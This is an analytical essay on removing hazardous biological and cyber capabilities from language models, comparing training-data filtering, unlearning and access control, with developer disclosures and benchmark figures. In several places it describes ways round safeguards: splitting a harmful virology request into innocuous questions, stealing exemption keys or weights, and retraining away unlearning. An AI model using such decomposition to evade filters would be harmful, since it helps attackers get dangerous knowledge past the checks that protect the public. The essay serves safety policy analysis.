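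If damage rose equally fast with forget set size in all the models, entanglement would explain only the starting level. A steeper rise in the more entangled models would suggest that entanglement contributes to the growth, but wouldn't prove it, because the formula for linear regression multiplies overlap by training length. The researchers would need to test every size twice, once with a fixed number of passes through the forget set and once with a fixed number of updates. If the steeper rise disappeared with a fixed number of updates, longer training would be the more likely cause, and entanglement would only determine how much harm each update does.

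## What follows for removing dangerous capabilities

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would separate the effect of size from that of entanglement, but developers already have to decide what to do about hazardous knowledge. Documents they published in 2025 and 2026 show that some filter their training data. The developers disclose much less about how much text the filters remove or how removing it affects the model.

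### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two models with downloadable weights, has the clearest statement about a released model. OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters to remove harmful text from the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The description is one sentence long and doesn't include the share of text removed or any effect on the models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

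Halving a dataset is a weak form of removal. If OpenAI dropped documents at random, the cut mostly removed rare details. A fact found in only one document had a 50% chance of surviving, while a fact found in ten had a 99.9% chance.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists "safety filtering before training" as one step in preparing public datasets for the 2026 model. That phrase could mean filtering out anything from weapons research to pornography.

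Anthropic has disclosed more about an experiment in data filtering than about its products. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the other on text from which a classifier had removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers replaced the removed material with other documents so that both models saw the same number of examples. At the threshold they chose, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP's hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop equal to a third of the unfiltered model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing. They found no significant drop in performance on science, general knowledge, mathematics, code or prose.

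The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above guessing, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose. The researchers give the classifier threshold (0.939) but not the share of text it removed, so we can't compare the size of this removal with others. They also found that a classifier can do well on tests and still filter poorly. A version of Claude with written instructions for spotting weapons content did best on artificial test documents, but when they added it as a second step, the filtered models scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than the unfiltered ones.

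Anthropic's post doesn't say whether any released model uses the filter. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions cleaning the training data by "deduplication and classification", and the company's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model describes removing illegal content. Neither description mentions hazardous knowledge. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, said that companies like Anthropic had the resources to filter but kept quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright risks.

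In these descriptions, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports using unlearning on a released model. Anthropic comes closest in *Claude Opus 4.7*, its announcement of a 2026 model, where it says it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. The remark doesn't name a method or report the effect on the model's other capabilities.

Anthropic also weakened a later model, Claude Fable 5, on requests for help with building advanced AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's methods included changing the prompt, light fine-tuning and steering vectors, which shift a model's activations while it runs. Methods like these suppress a capability on certain requests but don't delete it. Anthropic didn't tell users when it was weakening the model, and it has since changed the restriction.

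### A narrow or a wide cut through biology

A narrow cut would remove only text about making viruses more dangerous and leave medicine and ordinary virology alone. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes an attack that this would not stop. An attacker can split a plainly harmful request, such as how to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it, into ordinary questions. One might be which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Vaccine researchers ask the same question, so a narrow cut leaves the answer in the model.

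A model that reasons better can infer more from what is left, so a boundary that works for a small test model may be too narrow for the large model the developer releases.

Removing a wider range of knowledge takes out more of the pieces of a dangerous capability, but also much that doctors and biologists need. When Shilov and colleagues widened their filter from biology to include medicine, chemistry and earth science, the model got much worse at the added subjects but hardly any worse at biology than with the narrower filter. *Deep Ignorance* still treats filtering too little as the bigger concern, because even its keyword filter did little harm on most benchmarks. But most of those benchmarks test broad abilities, and wider removal would mainly affect specialists.

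Wybitul suggests drawing the boundary more finely by having experts break a dangerous project into the pieces of knowledge it requires, such as how to obtain a pathogen, grow it, purify it and operate the equipment. They would then estimate how often each piece is used for harmless and for harmful purposes. Wybitul proposes this for deciding who may see an answer, but a developer could use the same list to decide what to remove.

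The developer wouldn't need to remove every piece of knowledge that a dangerous project requires. If the project requires five pieces and the model can supply only four, the attacker has to find the fifth elsewhere. The best piece to remove is essential to the project, rarely useful for anything else, and hard to infer or look up. The international rules on chemical weapons are an encouraging precedent, because they list precursors as well as weapons. Wybitul concedes, though, that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of concepts that harmless work also needs, so that removing any of it would damage that work.

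### Facts and skills

All of this assumes that the danger comes from facts. An attacker also benefits from a model's general skills, such as planning a project, finding out why an experiment failed, or writing code. Harmless users need these skills at least as much.

Cybersecurity shows the difficulty. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with the previous model, Opus 4.8. The table compares both models with Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity, on three tests. In OSS-Fuzz, the model looks for unknown flaws at about 830 points in open-source programs. The other two tests start from known flaws in web browsers.

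| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, share of targets where the model caused at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

Anthropic gave neither Opus model deliberate practice, but the newer one produced six times as many working Firefox exploits as the older one, which Anthropic attributes to general gains in capability. Leaving out practice is much milder than removing a capability, and the training text presumably still contained plenty about security. Even so, a developer who wanted to reverse the gain would probably have to make the model worse at understanding code, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Anyone who repairs a flaw must first find it, so Anthropic allows Opus 5 to look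 for flaws in source code.

Opus 5 was much further behind Mythos 5 in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Exploitation may depend more on specialized knowledge, which would make it easier to remove separately. But the two models may differ in many other ways, so the gap is only weak evidence for this.

Skills depend on facts. A model that had never seen Python's syntax couldn't write Python. In principle, a developer can remove a skill by removing enough of the facts behind it, but removing Python's syntax would also stop the model from writing harmless programs in Python. Pochinkov and Schoots ran into a similar problem when they tried to separate Python from other code.

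Biology is somewhere in between. Wybitul cites a study in which leading models had more tacit knowledge than 94% of expert virologists. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people rarely write down in full. A model probably pieces it together from many papers and general reasoning, so a filter for hazardous documents may miss much of it.

### The case for removal

The best argument for removal is that hazardous knowledge makes up very little of what a model knows. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* rated less than 1% of web documents as more likely hazardous than not. Few people would miss this knowledge. Wybitul estimates that restricting every question about pathogens, even innocent ones, would affect only 0.85% of chatbot queries. Removal also doesn't require anyone to recognize an attacker, and it still works after someone steals the weights.

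The 0.85% is an average over all users, so it can hide large losses for a small group. If 2% of users sent all of those queries, and each asked as many questions as the average user, the restriction would affect more than 40% of their questions. The argument is strongest for a product with few such users, such as a coding assistant. It is weaker for a hospital research tool, which can't do without virology.

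A more serious objection is that a model can use a search tool to find the missing information. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use information in the prompt, and a search tool can add it there. Models now routinely search the web, so testing them without search can make removal look more protective than it is.

However, search can only return what someone has published. An attacker using search must also know what to ask and recognize wrong answers, and a model without background in the field will be less help with either. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also block or log suspicious searches. Removal should therefore help most with knowledge that is scattered or rarely written down. Filters are also most likely to miss such knowledge. Nobody has measured how much protection remains when a filtered model can search freely.

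### The case that dual use rules out clean removal

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez and colleagues, 2025) is a standard reference for the opposing view. Wybitul cites it and a paper by Cooper and colleagues (2024) for three difficulties: a capability's boundaries are unclear, removing one capability tends to damage others, and developers can't easily tell which training data produced a given capability.

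Wybitul adds an argument that would hold even if all three difficulties disappeared. A question about viral surface proteins is harmless from a vaccine researcher but may be harmful from someone else, and both use a model with the same weights. However precise an unlearning method is, it must either keep an answer that could help an attacker or remove one that the researcher needs.

That rules out perfect removal, but imperfect removal may be enough for a developer. Some knowledge has so few harmless uses that losing it is acceptable, and better methods, such as Rathi and Radford's token filtering, reduce the side effects of removing the rest. The argument against removal is much stronger for skills such as programming, where nearly everything an attacker needs also has ordinary uses.

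### Controlling who can use a capability

If the danger depends on who is asking, the developer could keep the knowledge in the model and check the user. In Wybitul's proposal, experts sort sensitive topics into categories and decide what proof users must provide for each. Users asking for protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR might need to pass an identity check, which costs less than $2 per user, and those asking about viral surface proteins might need a biosafety certificate. Whenever the model produces an answer in one of these categories, the system checks the user's credentials, then lets the answer through, logs it for review or refuses.

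The largest American developers have moved in this direction. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to offer GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities first to a group of testers and then through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes training the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Google also reserves its most cyber-capable model for vetted defenders, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

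A developer can move this boundary after release, whereas filtering the training data fixes it before training begins. When Anthropic decided to let Opus 5 look for flaws in source code, it only had to change the blocking system. Anthropic expected the new settings to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. A system that checks answers can also catch hazardous information that the model has just looked up, which removal can't do.

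The checks leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights, so protection depends on them working when people test them. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported that between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic found users attempting research that could have led to biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biology classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026.

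Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes two more ways access control could fail. An attacker might obtain an exemption or steal the login key of someone who has one. At the time, a few hundred users had exemptions from the biology blocks, not counting people cleared to handle highly sensitive information. An attacker might also steal the weights and run the model with no blocks at all. Anthropic considers both unlikely. Even a system that works perfectly links people's names to their questions and can shut out researchers in countries that don't issue the required certificates.

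Developers can combine the two approaches. Wybitul suggests concentrating each sensitive field in a small module that the model must switch on to answer questions about that field. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge. Wybitul had not tested this idea, but later experiments with GRAM showed that small models can learn several fields in removable parts. A developer could then give most users a version without, for example, the virology module, and an attacker who stole that version would not get the knowledge in that module.

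### Models that anyone can download

Access control doesn't work for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without a classifier or identity check and can train away the refusals. These models are no longer far behind the most capable ones. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked fourth on an index of model capability in July 2026.

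A developer who wants to publish weights therefore has to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model, remove it in a way that lasts, or accept the risk. Retraining has reversed most of the post-training unlearning methods that researchers have tested, so filtering the training data currently has the best evidence behind it. Filtering isn't complete protection, because users of an open model can connect it to any search tool, and a determined attacker can collect hazardous papers and train the model on them. One developer's precautions also achieve little if another publishes an equally capable model that kept the knowledge, because an attacker would use that model instead.

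For a model that runs only on the company's servers, access control seems to be a better main defence than removal, particularly for dangerous skills. Removal still makes sense as protection in case the weights are stolen, provided that users have little need for the lost knowledge.

### What a developer should report

Readers can't tell from most public statements about filtering whether removal worked or how much damage it did. Chen and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic is a good starting point for a better report, because it includes paired models, several thresholds and a separate test of harmless biology and chemistry.

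Developers should report damage to adjacent knowledge separately for each subject. For a biology filter, the subjects should include at least virology, immunology, medicine and chemistry, tested with questions that specialists would ask. The tests must also be large enough to detect small losses. Near 50% accuracy, a test with 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a real loss of several points could be reported as "no significant drop". Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,500 questions.

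Developers should compare an unlearned model with a retrained or filtered one, and a filtered model with an unfiltered twin, noting whether other text replaced what the filter removed. Training a second frontier model would cost too much, but a smaller pair is affordable. OpenAI needed 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors to train the larger gpt-oss model and almost ten times fewer for the smaller one, so an unfiltered twin of the smaller model would have added roughly a tenth to the larger run's computing time. Pairs at two or three sizes would also show whether the effects grow with scale.

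Results at several removal sizes would show whether damage rises gradually or suddenly. The developer should state each size as a share of tokens and list the subjects it covers. For unlearning, the developer should retune the protection of retained knowledge at each size and publish the whole trade-off curve. For filtering, the developer can vary the threshold, as Chen and colleagues did, and report how much text each setting removes.

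Developers who worry that such details would help attackers or competitors can report shares and scores while withholding the keyword list, the removed documents and the most sensitive test questions.

Chen and colleagues left recoverability for future work. To test it, a developer should show how hazardous knowledge returns as the model trains on more text, first ordinary text and then papers from the hazardous field. For unlearned models, the developer should also retrain on some of the removed facts and test the model on the others, as Deeb and Roger did. The developer should also repeat the hazardous questions with relevant documents in the prompt and with a search tool, because attackers will have both.
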